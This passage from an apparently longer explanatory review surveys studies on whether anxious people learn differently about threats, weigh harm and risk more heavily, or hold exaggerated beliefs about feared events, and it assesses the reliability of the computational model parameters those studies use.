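The learning rate depends only on the ratio of volatility to noise. If the dog really moves 1 meter a day and the sound is off by 4 meters, the walker should use a learning rate of 0.22. A walker who thinks the sound is off by only 2 meters will use 0.39, and so will one who thinks the dog moves 2 meters a day. Their guesses will be identical every day, but they would need different corrections, because one is wrong about noise and the other about volatility.

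### Adjusting too little when the odds change

Browning, Behrens and colleagues (2015), in *Anxious individuals have difficulty learning the causal statistics of aversive environments*, tested whether anxious people learn faster when the odds become unstable. They analyzed data from 30 of the 31 people they recruited. On each trial, one of two shapes carried an electric shock, and participants tried to choose the other. A number inside each shape showed how strong its shock would be, up to a level the participant had rated 7 out of 10 for pain. In the stable block, one shape carried the shock 75 percent of the time. In the volatile block, the more dangerous shape carried it 80 percent of the time, but the shapes swapped roles every 20 trials.

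Participants learned faster in the volatile block. The least anxious participants raised their learning rate about as much as an ideal learner would, and more anxious participants raised it less. The correlation between this increase and trait anxiety, a questionnaire measure of how anxious someone generally is, was −0.42. But anxiety was not significantly related to the average learning rate, or to how people weighed the chance of a shock against its strength.

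This suggests that anxious people have trouble telling bad luck from real change, which is different from always expecting the worst. Someone who learns at the same moderate speed in every situation will overreact when a placid dog snaps once and be slow to notice when a placid dog has become dangerous. They will overestimate the danger at some times and underestimate it at others.

The questionnaire that Browning and colleagues used also picks up depression. Gagne, Zika and colleagues therefore separated the symptoms that anxiety and depression share, known as internalizing symptoms, from those specific to each in *Impaired adaptation of learning to contingency volatility in internalizing psychopathology* (2020). In their first experiment, 86 people, some of them patients with generalized anxiety disorder or major depression, played one version of the task for money and another to avoid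 shocks. In the second, 147 people played online to win money or avoid losing it.

In both experiments, people with more internalizing symptoms adjusted their learning rate less to volatility. The estimated effects were −0.18 and −0.16, though the 95 percent interval for the second (−0.32 to −0.01) barely excluded zero. Symptoms specific to anxiety made no detectable difference. The gap was widest after good outcomes in the volatile block, such as avoiding a shock. People with many symptoms didn't show the same boost in learning from these outcomes as people with few symptoms. Outside the laboratory, that could make someone slow to realize that a danger has passed.

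### Learning more from harm than from safety

An expectation of harm can also become too high if harm raises it more than safety lowers it. Wise and Dolan (2020), in *Associations between aversive learning processes and transdiagnostic psychiatric symptoms*, looked for this in 400 people who played an online game. Players steered a spaceship through belts of asteroids, each with a gap at the top, the bottom or both. The chance of a gap in each place changed during the game, and players had to get into position before they could see the gaps. The researchers estimated how much each player learned from danger and from safety.

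In their planned analysis, people who felt more anxious at the time learned faster from safety and behaved as though the game was safer. *A computational account of threat-related attentional bias* had reported the same unexpected link in an earlier laboratory experiment with shocks, where people who felt more anxious at the time learned faster when no shock came.

Wise and Dolan then separated worry and other mental symptoms from physical ones such as a racing heart. People with more mental symptoms learned more from danger, learned less from safety and behaved as though safety was less likely. People with more physical symptoms showed the opposite pattern on all three measures. A single anxiety score mixes the two kinds, so opposite effects could cancel out. But this analysis was exploratory and the effects were small. The estimates of learning from danger and from safety were also negatively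 correlated (−0.49), which makes them harder to separate.

### Inferring that the situation has changed

Both of these accounts assume that people have one expectation, which each outcome raises or lowers. People might instead recognize distinct situations, such as a dangerous period and a safe one, and switch between them. In *Trait anxiety is associated with hidden state inference during aversive reversal learning*, Zika, Wiech and colleagues (2023) tested this with 89 healthy volunteers. Participants saw symbols and moved a slider to show how likely they thought a painful shock was after each one. For one of the symbols, the true chance switched without warning between 90 and 10 percent in one session, 75 and 25 in another, and 60 and 40 in a third. Not everyone took part in every session.

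Because the researchers asked for a probability on every trial, they could compare people's beliefs with the actual chance of a shock. The more anxious participants were often more accurate. When the chance of a shock was low, the less anxious half overestimated it by 23.7 percentage points and the more anxious half by 13.8. When it was high, both halves underestimated it by about 5 points.

More anxious participants also changed their ratings more steeply after a switch, mainly in the 90/10 session. Across sessions, they learned less from one-off surprises. In the 90/10 session, the more anxious participants were, the better a model that switches between situations fitted them relative to a gradual learning model (correlation 0.39). But that session had only 37 participants, and the link did not appear in the 75/25 session, which had 88.

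Switching is a good strategy when the situation really does switch, as it did here, but it could cause trouble after treatment. Someone who meets friendly dogs in a clinic may conclude that the clinic is safe without changing what they expect from dogs on the street. They may also return to their old expectation after one bad encounter. Zika and colleagues suggest this could help explain why fears come back, but they did not test for relapse.

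### Eight experiments with no consistent link

Researchers have described anxious people as adjusting too little, learning too much from harm and switching too readily. Other studies, described in the review *Understanding learning through uncertainty and bias*, found no relationship between anxiety and learning rates. To try to resolve the disagreement, Satti, Wille and colleagues (2025) ran eight experiments with 820 people in total, reported in *Absence of Systematic Effects of Internalizing Psychopathology on Learning Under Uncertainty*.

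Their main test was an online game in which a predator attacks from the center of a circle. Before each attack, players place a flame where they expect the predator to strike. If they guess well, they scare it off and earn points. Otherwise, it catches them and they hear a scream. The attacks cluster around one direction, which occasionally shifts, so small errors are mostly noise, while a large error probably means the direction has shifted.

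Among the 563 people in the main analysis, those with more internalizing symptoms predicted the predator's attacks no less accurately and did not learn at a noticeably different rate. Satti and colleagues separated each person's learning into a fixed rate and a part that rose when the predator seemed to have moved. Internalizing symptoms had a correlation of 0.003 with the fixed rate and −0.039 with the adaptive part. Players took the game seriously. Their median rating of how much they wanted to avoid the predator was 95 out of 100, and more anxious people found the game more frightening. Players also learned more from large errors than from small ones, as they should.

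A result that isn't statistically significant could just mean the study was too small. Satti and colleagues therefore calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. For the fixed learning rate, the factor was 20.8, meaning the data were about 21 times as probable if there was no link as if there was one. The factors were 13.3 for the adaptive part and 17.9 for accuracy. These numbers depend on how strong a link is assumed under the alternative hypothesis, and they are much stronger evidence against a moderate link than against a tiny one.

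Three of the experiments also included versions of the two-option task that partly or fully replicated Gagne and colleagues' version. In one, 179 people sought rewards while the odds were stable in one phase and volatile in the other, with the order varied. People with more symptoms adjusted slightly more to volatility, if anything (estimate 0.08, 95 percent interval −0.03 to 0.20). They also did no worse at the task, choosing the better option 79 percent of the time in the stable phase, compared with 78 percent for people with fewer symptoms. However, the Bayes factors for performance were only about 1.5, too weak to show that the groups were the same.

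### Varying volatility and noise separately

Most of the earlier studies changed the volatility (how often the odds change) and left the noise (how much outcomes vary by chance) roughly constant, so their results couldn't show which of the two anxious people misjudge. McCoy and Lawson (2025), in *The relationship between anxious traits and learning about changes*, varied both. In their first experiment, with 80 people, more anxious participants became more likely to switch after a failure when the noise increased, as though they mistook bad luck for change. In a preregistered replication attempt with 160 people, anxiety instead affected how often people stayed with a choice after a success, and the effect depended on both noise and volatility.

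In *Dissociating volatility and stochasticity reveals transdiagnostic computational signatures of psychopathology*, Fang and Piray (2026) asked a much larger sample of 2,532 people to catch bags of coins dropped by a hidden bird. The bird moved around, which made the task volatile, and wind blew the bags off course, which added noise. Each of four blocks combined high or low volatility with high or low noise. On average, people learned faster when the bird moved more and slower when the wind was stronger.

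Some participants did the reverse for either the wind or the bird's movement. Fang and Piray classified 349 as blind to stochasticity because they learned faster when the wind got stronger, as if the bird had moved. Another 315 learned more slowly when the bird moved more, as if its movements were only wind. The first group had more internalizing symptoms than the second. This fits the idea that anxious people mistake random variation for real change, but the comparison leaves out most of the sample. Internalizing scores did not differ significantly across groups when the researchers also included participants who responded normally to both.

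Across all participants, internalizing symptoms were unrelated to how people adjusted to either volatility or noise. People with more symptoms tended to have a higher baseline learning rate, meaning they learned more from each outcome whatever the conditions. Fang and Piray found the same link in 723 people who played two simpler games, one about finding treasure and the other about avoiding jellyfish. The link was stronger in the jellyfish game, where players could lose points, and wasn't significant in the treasure game alone.

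A high baseline learning rate could make earlier results misleading. Suppose one person raises their learning rate from 0.4 to 0.7 when the odds start to change. Someone who already learns at 0.8 can add at most 0.2, because the rate can't exceed 1. They will look less responsive to volatility even if they notice it just as well. Fang and Piray suggest that studies which varied only volatility may have been affected by this limit. The limit doesn't fully explain Browning and colleagues' result, because they found no significant link between anxiety and the average learning rate.

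Learning too fast makes someone's expectation of harm jump around, but it doesn't make the expectation too high on average, as long as they learn equally fast from safety. Suppose a walker correctly thinks that a dog snaps 10 percent of the time, and then it snaps. With a learning rate of 0.5, the walker's expectation jumps to 55 percent, and four uneventful encounters then bring it down to about 3 percent. If the walker starts avoiding the dog right after the snap, those encounters never happen and the expectation stays at 55 percent.

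Expectations about change might also differ before learning begins. In *Anhedonia and Anxious Arousal Are Associated With Distinct Expectations*, Duda, Cannon and colleagues (2026) analyzed data from 223 people who played a game about losses and a matching game about gains. They found that people with more physical symptoms of anxiety started the loss game expecting the odds to be more changeable than in the gain game. The effect was small, and ordinary learning rates were again unrelated to symptoms.

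### Why do the results conflict?

Chance probably explains some of the conflict. In a study of 30 people, a correlation must reach about 0.36 to be statistically significant. If the true correlation were 0.25, a study of that size would detect it only about a quarter of the time, and would overestimate the correlation whenever it did. The 95 percent interval around Browning and colleagues' correlation of −0.42 runs from about −0.68 to −0.07, so their data are compatible with a strong link or a very weak one. Gagne and colleagues' result is harder to attribute to chance because they found it in two separate samples.

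The links in the larger studies are weak. Fang and Piray's main result corresponds to a correlation of about 0.07, so internalizing symptoms account for about half a percent of the variation in baseline learning rates. The predator game study had only about a 40 percent chance of detecting a link that small. The two studies therefore may not disagree, although the link with one of Satti and colleagues' measures, the average learning rate, was slightly in the opposite direction (−0.04). Even if the link is real, it is far too weak to predict whether a particular anxious person learns unusually fast.

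Some of the measures are also unreliable. Satti and colleagues compared estimates from two halves of each person's data. The fixed learning rate in the predator game was fairly consistent, with a correlation of 0.81 between the halves. In the two-option task, the change in learning rate between stable and volatile phases had a correlation of only 0.14. With a measure that inconsistent, a true correlation of 0.42 with anxiety would show up as about 0.16, and even a perfect correlation would show up as only about 0.37. Browning and colleagues may have measured the change more reliably. If they didn't, they were lucky to find such a large correlation. Gagne and colleagues' model passed a parameter recovery test, which shows that the model can be fitted accurately but doesn't show that people behave consistently.

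The type of participant doesn't seem to explain the conflict. Satti and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to patients, since they recruited none. But they cite a large study of people with anxiety and depression, by Suddell and colleagues, that also found no convincing evidence of impaired learning. Fang and Piray, who did find a link, recruited from the general population.

Differences between tasks matter more. Browning and colleagues inferred learning from choices, Zika and colleagues asked for probabilities, and Satti and colleagues recorded where people put a flame. In its assessment of the eight experiments, eLife judged the methods solid but asked for more discussion of how they differed from earlier designs. In *Computational modeling of threat learning reveals links with anxiety and neuroanatomy*, Abend, Burk and colleagues (2022) measured learning from sweat. They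 showed two faces to 111 patients with anxiety disorders and 104 healthy people, and usually followed one of the faces with a scream. In more anxious people, the skin's response to the harmless face took longer to fade. They may have still believed the face was dangerous, or their bodies may have kept reacting after they knew it was harmless.

A scream from a computer might also be too mild to reveal a learning problem. Satti and colleagues compared screams with shocks in a laboratory study of 29 people. Shocks produced a stronger skin response, but people learned at about the same rate from both. The sample was small, and most anxious people fear something other than shocks. We have no particular reason to expect someone with a phobia of dogs to be bad at learning which shapes signal shocks.

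### False beliefs with normal learning

Even if anxious people learn normally in the laboratory, they could still be badly wrong about the thing they fear. Suppose a walker was bitten as a child and now thinks that any dog has a 50 percent chance of biting. With an ordinary learning rate of 0.1, the walker would need 38 encounters without a bite to bring that estimate below 1 percent. Passing a dog every day would achieve this in under six weeks, but a walker with the same learning rate who always crossed the street to avoid dogs would still believe 50 percent decades later.

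Laboratory tasks mostly remove this obstacle. On every trial of Browning and colleagues' experiment, the screen showed which shape had carried the shock, whichever one the participant had picked. Participants could therefore learn about the dangerous shape even while avoiding it, whereas someone who detours around a dog doesn't find out whether it would have bitten.

But few people manage to completely avoid what they fear. *Computation in Psychotherapy, or How Computational Psychiatry Can Aid Learning-Based Psychological Therapies* raises this as an objection to the idea that avoidance alone keeps anxiety growing. Successful avoidance provides no evidence about the danger, but each unavoidable encounter that ends well should make the danger seem a little smaller, so the fear should slowly fade. If the walker met one unavoidable dog a month, the 38 encounters would take just over three years.

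The argument fails if the person doesn't consistently consider that the situation might be safe. A walker who thinks "it would have bitten me if the owner hadn't been holding the leash" can pass hundreds of dogs without becoming less afraid. The same walker might still learn to predict well where an on-screen predator will strike next.

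## Do anxious people weigh harm and risk more heavily?

Anxious people might know the odds and still avoid a risk because harm or uncertainty matters more to them. Researchers have tested this in two main ways. Some tell people the exact odds, so nobody has to learn them. Others let people learn the odds and use a model to estimate learning separately from how much each outcome matters. Caution that remains after accounting for learning in either way looks like a value, though it can still come from a belief. Findings are mixed on whether anxious people have more of this caution.

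### Gambles with stated odds

Charpentier, Aylward and colleagues (2017), in *Enhanced Risk Aversion, But Not Loss Aversion, in Unmedicated Pathological Anxiety*, asked 25 people with generalized anxiety disorder and 23 healthy people to choose between gambles and sure amounts of money. Every gamble had 50-50 odds, and participants knew this. In gain-only trials, they could take a sure gain or gamble on getting either a larger gain or nothing. In mixed trials, they could take nothing or accept an even chance of winning one amount and losing another. The researchers fitted this formula to each person's choices:

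Worth of a gamble = ½ × gain^*a* − ½ × *m* × loss^*a*

A sure amount is worth that amount raised to the power *a*. If *a* is below 1, each extra pound adds less value than the one before, so the person is risk-averse and prefers a sure £10 to an even chance of £20. The multiplier *m* measures loss aversion, and at 2 a loss counts twice as much as an equal gain. Gain-only trials involve no losses, so choices in them depend only on *a*. The researchers can therefore work out *a* from those trials first, then *m* from the mixed trials.

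The anxious group was more averse to risk, with an average *a* of 0.56 compared with 0.88 in the healthy group. The groups were almost equally averse to losses, with an average *m* of 2.01 and 2.07. The evidence for both findings is modest, because the data were only about three times as probable if risk aversion differed between the groups as if it didn't, and about three times as probable if loss aversion was the same as if it differed.

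Charpentier and colleagues suggest that anxious people may overestimate the chance of the worse outcome. If so, *a* measures a belief, even though this looks like a difference in values. Participants knew that the odds were 50-50, but they may have chosen as though the worse outcome was more likely.

As a rough check, the table compares the group averages with an imaginary pessimist who has the healthy group's values but acts as though every 50-50 gamble had a 34 percent chance of winning.

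| Person | Sure amount worth as much as an even chance of £20 | Smallest win that justifies an even chance of losing £10 |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy average | £9.06 | £22.93 |
| Anxious average | £5.85 | £34.57 |
| Pessimist with healthy values | £5.85 | £48.64 |

On gain-only gambles, the pessimist and the average anxious person have the same limit whatever the stakes, so those trials can't distinguish a false belief from risk aversion. The mixed gambles can, because the pessimist would demand a much larger win than the average anxious person does. Overestimated risk could explain the whole result only if anxious people were less pessimistic when they could lose money, or minded losses less than healthy people do. Neither seems very likely. But the averages come from only 48 people, and a mixture of pessimism and risk aversion would also fit.

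In *Risk and Loss Aversion and Attitude to COVID and Vaccines*, Ferrari, Alexander and Seriès (2025) adapted the same task to run online and found the reverse pattern. They compared 54 people who scored above a cutoff on a generalized anxiety questionnaire with 61 who scored below it. The more anxious group was more averse to losses, with an average *m* of 2.54 compared with 2.13, but the groups did not differ noticeably in risk aversion.

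The difference in loss aversion was not robust. It was significant when the fitting method allowed the two groups to have different typical values. A version that treated everyone as one population fitted the data slightly better, but in it the correlation between anxiety and loss aversion was only 0.17, which was not quite significant. Ferrari and colleagues also found no link between loss aversion and trait anxiety, although scores on the two anxiety questionnaires had a correlation of 0.83.

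The two studies may disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Ferrari and colleagues' averages imply that the more anxious group would need a win of about £27 to risk losing £10, and the less anxious group about £23. In both studies, anxious participants, on average, wanted a larger win before risking a loss. The studies differ mainly on gain-only gambles, where Ferrari and colleagues' two groups had nearly the same limits.

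The way participants were paid may have contributed to this. Ferrari and colleagues told people to win as much as possible, showed them the result of every gamble and paid a bonus of up to £1. They suspect this encouraged people to gamble more than they normally would. Charpentier and colleagues picked ten gambles at random, averaged the results and adjusted each person's payment by the average. The anxious participants in Charpentier and colleagues' study also had a diagnosis, while Ferrari and colleagues recruited from the general population.

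A person may have a high *m* because they dread a possible loss while waiting for the outcome, rather than because they find losing worse. *Asymmetric Anticipatory Emotions and Economic Preferences* describes a model in which stronger dread makes a gamble less attractive, just as stronger loss aversion does. That dread is part of the harm that fear itself does. It probably had little time to build up in Ferrari and colleagues' task, where the result appeared within seconds, but someone who fears a medical test or a flight may dread it for weeks.

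### Unpleasant pictures in exchange for points

Losing a little money is unlike the things anxious people usually fear. Mehta, Hakimi and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Mechanisms of Approach-Avoidance Conflict*, instead used unpleasant pictures and sounds, such as images of violence and recordings of screams. Their 480 participants moved a figure to one of nine positions between a sun, which stood for something pleasant to see and hear, and a cloud, which stood for something unpleasant. Moving the figure toward one side raised the chance of that side's outcome, which ranged from 10 to 90 percent. On many trials, only the cloud came with points, so participants had to decide how much unpleasantness the points were worth.

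Healthy participants needed an average of about 3.5 points to make up for the unpleasant outcome, while people with depression or anxiety disorders needed about 3.0. The anxious and depressed group therefore seemed to weigh harm slightly less. The difference came mainly from women. When Mehta and colleagues added 478 people from an earlier sample and looked at each diagnosis separately, they found lower values in people with generalized anxiety, social anxiety and panic disorder.

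The result fits poorly with the idea that anxiety makes all harm matter more. But the model measures the harm only relative to the points, which participants could not exchange for money. A lower number could mean that someone minded the pictures less or cared more about scoring points. People who said the pictures made them more anxious or uncomfortable tended to have higher numbers, with a correlation of 0.34, so the measure reflects at least some of their dislike.

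### Coins and screams

In *Approach-avoidance reinforcement learning as a translational and computational model of anxiety-related avoidance*, participants had to learn the odds for themselves. On each of 200 trials, they chose between two pictures. One picture, the conflict option, could produce a coin, a scream mixed with a high-pitched noise, both or neither. The other, the safe option, could produce a coin but never a scream. The coins counted toward a cash bonus, and the conflict option produced them more often on average. The chances of a coin or a scream changed gradually during the game, and nobody told the participants that one option was safe.

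The researchers' model gives each person an estimate of how likely each option is to produce a coin and a scream. It has separate learning rates for coins and screams, and it multiplies each probability by the person's sensitivity to that outcome:

Pull of an option = coin sensitivity × chance of a coin − scream sensitivity × chance of a scream

People are more likely to choose the option with the stronger pull. The model estimates learning rates and sensitivities separately, so the task seems well suited to telling beliefs from values.

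The researchers ran the experiment on one sample and then repeated it on another, after registering their prediction. The sample sizes are 372 and 627 in the abstract, which match the numbers left after exclusions, but 369 and 629 in the results section. The difference is too small to affect the conclusions.

In both samples, people who reported feeling more anxious during the task chose the safe option more often and collected fewer coins. They also gave screams more weight relative to coins, as measured by the ratio of coin sensitivity to scream sensitivity. These links were weak. Anxiety's link with the ratio was equivalent to a correlation of about 0.15, or roughly 2 percent of the variation between people. Scream sensitivity alone was significantly related to anxiety only in the second sample, so some anxious participants may have disliked the screams no more than others did but wanted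 the coins less.

People who felt more anxious also had a lower learning rate for screams, so they differed in how they formed beliefs as well as in what they seemed to value. But the ratio of sensitivities explained much more of the link between anxiety and avoidance. In the first sample, the ratio contributed over four times as much as the learning rate, whose contribution was not significant in either sample.

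Participants set the volume on their own headphones, so the scream may have been louder for some of them, which could explain even the ratio's contribution. When the researchers accounted for how unpleasant each person found the sounds, anxious people still avoided the conflict option more, but the ratio no longer explained why. We would expect this if the ratio measured how unpleasant the screams were. We can't tell from this whether anxious people are more bothered by the same sound or were listening to a louder one.

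Feeling anxious during a ten-minute game is also different from being an anxious person. People with more symptoms of anxiety or depression reported more anxiety during the task, but they did not avoid the conflict option significantly more. People who generally try to escape unpleasant feelings avoided it more in the first sample, but not in the second. Only about 16 percent of the first sample and 20 percent of the second had clinically relevant anxiety, so a study of patients might find a stronger link between symptoms and avoidance.

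### An automatic tendency to hold back

Avoidance may also be an automatic reaction. Mkrtchian, Aylward and colleagues (2017), in *Modeling Avoidance in Mood and Anxiety Disorders Using Reinforcement Learning*, looked for such a reaction in 43 people with mood or anxiety disorders and 58 healthy people. Participants saw abstract images and learned by trial and error whether to press a button or do nothing for each one. They could win points with some images and avoid losing points with others.

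People tend to act when they expect a reward and hold back when they expect a punishment. This makes it hard to learn that pressing the button prevents a loss. The researchers' model represents the tendency by adding a bias to the learned value of pressing:

Pull toward pressing = learned value of pressing + general tendency to press + bias × value of the image

Suppose a person has learned that pressing has a value of −0.2 and doing nothing has a value of −0.8, so pressing is better. If the image itself has a value of −0.5 and the bias is 1.5, the bias subtracts 0.75 from the pull toward pressing, lowering it to −0.95. This is below the −0.8 for doing nothing, so if the person has no general tendency to press, they will usually do nothing and lose points, even though they have learned the right response and want to avoid the loss.

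The task can distinguish this bias against pressing from a strong dislike of losing because pressing sometimes prevents a loss. In those cases, someone who dislikes losing more should press more often, as long as their bias is small, while someone with a strong bias will press less often. If pressing never prevented a loss, both people would just look cautious.

On average, the patients had a stronger avoidance bias than the healthy group. The difference was clearest when a red screen warned that a random electric shock might come, whatever the participant did, and it was not significant when participants knew they were safe. No other parameter differed between the groups. This suggests that stress can make some patients hold back even when their beliefs and values give them good reason to act.

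However, 27 of the 43 patients had both generalized anxiety disorder and major depression, so the study can't show which condition mattered. The bias also was not reliably linked to how anxious people said they were. The overall group difference only just reached significance (*p* = 0.042) and needs confirmation, because the researchers compared several parameters.

### When learning looks like dislike

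As with a single dog bite, we can't tell learning from dislike after a single scream, because the scream changes the next choice only through the product of learning rate and sensitivity. The table compares two players who start out expecting no screams from the conflict option. The slow learner has a learning rate of 0.1 and a sensitivity of 6, and the fast learner has a learning rate of 0.3 and a sensitivity of 2.

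| What has happened | Pull lost for the slow learner who minds screams more | Pull lost for the fast learner who minds them less |
|---|---|---|
| One scream | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Two screams in a row | 1.14 | 1.02 |
| Ten screams in a row | 3.91 | 1.94 |
| One scream, then five quiet trials | 0.35 | 0.10 |

After *n* screams in a row, the lost pull is sensitivity × [1 − (1 − learning rate)^*n*]. A second scream makes the players' choices differ only slightly. If the conflict option's extra coins were worth 1 unit of pull, the slow learner would choose it about 47 percent of the time and the fast learner about 50 percent. An observer would need thousands of such choices to detect the difference reliably.

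Quiet trials help too, because the fast learner recovers sooner. But a player gets quiet trials only by choosing the conflict option again, so the people who avoid it most provide the least evidence about why they avoid it.

### Can the estimates be trusted?

One basic check is parameter recovery on simulated data. In the coins-and-screams study, the true and recovered values correlated at 0.77 to 0.86. Ferrari and colleagues found correlations of at least 0.64 for their gambling model. They also tried a model of reaction times, but it recovered some parameters so poorly that they set its results aside.

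Good recovery shows that the task provides enough data to estimate the numbers, but not that the researchers have interpreted them correctly, because the simulated people follow the same model the researchers fit. Suppose researchers instead simulated the pessimist who has ordinary values but expects to win only 34 percent of even gambles. Charpentier and colleagues' model would fit the pessimist's choices well, with an *a* of about 0.56 and an *m* of about 2.4, and the researchers would conclude that the pessimist was unusually averse to both risk and loss.

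Results can also depend on the fitting method. In the coins-and-screams study, the first method produced highly correlated estimates, so the researchers tried a second. The second method reproduced the result about the ratio of sensitivities, but not the link between anxiety and slower learning about screams. The apparent slower learning may therefore have come from the fitting method.

Another check is whether people get similar scores when they repeat a task. Mkrtchian, Valton and Roiser (2023), in *Reliability of Decision-Making and Reinforcement Learning Computational Parameters*, tested 50 healthy people twice, two weeks apart. They used a version of the gambling task and a learning task in which four options could bring rewards, punishments, both or neither. They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which is close to 1 when each person's scores change little between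 sessions compared with the differences between people. Researchers usually call values below 0.4 poor and values above 0.75 excellent.

Retest reliability looks much worse for the button-pressing task that Mkrtchian and colleagues used in their earlier approach. *Improving the Reliability of the Pavlovian Go/No-Go Task for Computational Psychiatry Research* (Zorowitz, Karni and colleagues, 2025) reviews three retest studies of this task, which measures automatic biases. The table compares one of their figures with results from the other tasks. The studies calculated reliability in slightly different ways, so small differences between the numbers don't mean much.

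| Parameter | Task | Time between sessions | Retest reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk aversion | Gambles with stated odds | 2 weeks | 0.78 |
| Loss aversion | Gambles with stated odds | 2 weeks | 0.68 |
| Dislike of unpleasant pictures relative to points | Sun and cloud | 1 year | 0.70 |
| Punishment learning rate | Four options | 2 weeks | 0.63 |
| Punishment sensitivity | Four options | 2 weeks | 0.45 |
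| Punishment learning rate | Coins and screams | At least 10 days | −0.45 |
| Automatic bias | Button pressing | 6 to 18 months | 0.10 |

The negative figure means that people with a high learning rate for screams in one session tended to have a low one in the next. Practice, a change in volume or the small number of screams could explain this. Whatever the reason, a single session of that task is a very poor measure of how fast a particular person usually learns from punishment.

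Unreliable measures also make real links look weaker. At a reliability of 0.45, a true correlation of 0.30 with anxiety would show up as about 0.20 at most. This may be one reason the links in these studies are so weak. *Reliability of gamified reinforcement learning in densely sampled longitudinal assessments* found similarly low reliability when people played a learning game repeatedly, with figures of 0.53 for the learning rate for losses, 0.34 for reward sensitivity and 0.23 for the learning rate for wins.

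Better tasks and statistics can improve reliability. When Mkrtchian, Valton and Roiser analyzed both sessions in one model, their reliability estimate for punishment sensitivity rose from 0.45 to 0.64. Zorowitz and colleagues turned the button-pressing task into a game about repairing robots. In their first version, people became so good with practice that some parameters were still unreliable. They then introduced more robots, each for a shorter time, so that participants had to keep learning. Reliability in that version ranged from 0.70 to 0.99.

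We may learn little about an individual even from reliable estimates. In the four-option task, people's parameters from the first session predicted their later choices better than chance, but no better than the group's average parameters did. In the gambling task, people's own parameters predicted their later choices more accurately than the average did. So risk aversion is a fairly stable trait, but someone who always overestimates the chance of a bad outcome would also get a stable score.

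### Do the numbers mean the same thing in another task?

A parameter that measures how much someone minds harm should stay similar when the harm or the rules change. Mkrtchian and colleagues warn that computational models are often specific to their context, and the studies of anxiety support this. More anxious people gave more weight to screams relative to coins, but people with anxiety or depression gave less weight to unpleasant pictures relative to points. Findings about learning also differ. The researchers who used coins and screams found that people who felt anxious learned more slowly from punishment, while a meta-analysis they cite found faster learning in people with more symptoms of anxiety and depression.

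Parameters with the same name can also measure different things. In Mkrtchian and colleagues' 2017 model, the avoidance bias grows as a person learns that an image is bad. In Zorowitz and colleagues' robot game, it is a fixed bias against pressing that applies from the first trial whenever points are at stake. A person who presses readily at first but hesitates after several losses could have a strong bias under the first definition and a weak one under the second.

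Ferrari and colleagues tested whether risk aversion and loss aversion in the gambling task were related to caution outside the laboratory. They asked participants about vaccination, masks and following government guidelines during the COVID pandemic. Neither measure was related to how cautious people had been. This may be partly because the questionnaire counted vaccination as the cautious choice, while some people saw the vaccine as the greater risk. Here too, people with the same value could behave in opposite ways, depending on what they believed.

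A better design would measure beliefs before asking people to choose. Usée, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-Based Behavioral Modeling of Human Associative Learning*, point out that most learning tasks make people learn the odds and act on them at the same time. In their experiment, 50 people searched for coins hidden under circles on a screen. Some patterns of circles hid more coins, and some carried a higher risk of an unpleasant electric shock. In the first phase, participants had to search every circle, so they couldn't avoid any. After each search, they estimated how many coins the pattern hid and how likely it was to bring a shock.

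In the second phase, participants could leave a pattern whenever they liked. In the third, the researchers told them there would be no more shocks, which serves the same purpose as putting a trusted muzzle on a dog. Anyone who believed this and still left the formerly dangerous patterns early would have had some reason other than expecting a shock. Usée and colleagues' paper analyzes only the first phase. The best-fitting model for that phase included a bias in what people expected before they had learned anything.

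## What do people with phobias say they believe, and what changes with treatment?

When asked directly about the events they fear, people with anxiety disorders usually rate them as both more likely and worse than other people do. Butler and Mathews found this in 1983 in people with generalized anxiety disorder, and McManus, Clark and Hackmann, in *Specificity of cognitive biases in social phobia and their role in recovery*, note that studies have found the same in several anxiety disorders. Because people who overestimate how likely a threat is also tend to overestimate how bad it would be, a single set of ratings doesn't show which estimate drives the avoidance.

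### How likely, and how bad?

According to *Probability and cost biases in social phobia* (Nelson, Lickel and colleagues, 2010), people with social phobia tend to believe that embarrassing events are extremely likely and that the consequences would be awful or unbearable. As with the walker who thinks any dog bite means rabies, someone who rates the consequences as very bad may hold a false belief about them, for example that one awkward silence will end a friendship.

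*Cognitive Biases in Generalized Social Phobia* (Foa, Franklin and colleagues, 1996) tested whether recovery depends more on seeing embarrassment as less likely or as less terrible. People with social phobia rated both before and after cognitive behavioral therapy, 14 weeks apart. The therapy combines examining frightening thoughts with practice in feared situations. Lower ratings of how terrible embarrassment would be statistically explained the patients' improvement, but lower ratings of its likelihood did not. With only two measurements, we can't tell whether people improved because embarrassment seemed less terrible or whether it seemed less terrible because they had improved. Later studies disagree about which rating matters more.

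People can also change their estimates without changing what they do. In the 2024 pilot trial *Low-intensity mindfulness and cognitive–behavioral therapy for social anxiety*, two groups came to differ in how likely they thought social mishaps were, but the trial found no detectable difference in avoidance or overall symptoms. A pilot trial could easily miss a modest difference in avoidance.

In *Evaluating Perceived Probability of Threat-Relevant Outcomes and Temporal Orientation in Flying Phobia*, Mavromoustakos, Clark and Rock (2016) asked people to imagine disasters such as a collision five minutes after takeoff, and to rate the chance of each from 0 to 100 percent. Elsey and Kindt cite this study among those in which people with specific phobias expected more harm than others did. But even 1 percent is far too high for a midair collision, so people without a phobia could greatly overestimate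 the risk too. Higher ratings show that the groups' beliefs differ, but we need the accident record to know how wrong each group is.

Hengen and Alpers (2019), in *What's the Risk?*, surveyed 630 people about spiders, snakes and everyday worries. They asked separately about the chance of meeting the animal, being physically harmed and panicking. Fear of snakes correlated only 0.07 with the expected chance of meeting a snake, but 0.50 with expected bodily harm from these animals and 0.70 with expected panic around snakes.

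People's fear of snakes was more closely related to what they expected to feel than to what they expected the snake to do. Some of this difference comes from the questions themselves, because saying you would panic near a snake is close to saying you are afraid of snakes. The expectation of panic may also be quite accurate, unlike the expectation of being bitten.

### Worry and avoidance in daily life

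People's survey answers may not match what they do later that day. In *The role of anxiety and gender in anticipation and avoidance*, Smith, Jones and colleagues (2022) followed 124 people aged 8 to 18 for a week. Of these, 70 had an anxiety disorder. Each morning, participants answered a phone prompt about what they were most worried about that day, how worried they were and how bad they expected it to be. In later prompts, they reported whether the event had happened and whether they had tried to avoid it.

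Participants were more likely to try to avoid an event when they were more worried than usual. Each extra point of worry on a five-point scale was associated with about 63 percent higher odds of trying to avoid it. How bad they expected the event to be predicted how bad they later said it was, but had no detectable link with avoidance.

This fits the idea that people avoid things partly to escape an unpleasant feeling. But the researchers didn't ask how likely participants thought the event was, and people may worry more about an event because they think it is more likely. Participants also reported few attempts to avoid events, and some events, such as a class presentation, are hard to avoid however worried someone is.

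### Calling it harmless and leaving anyway

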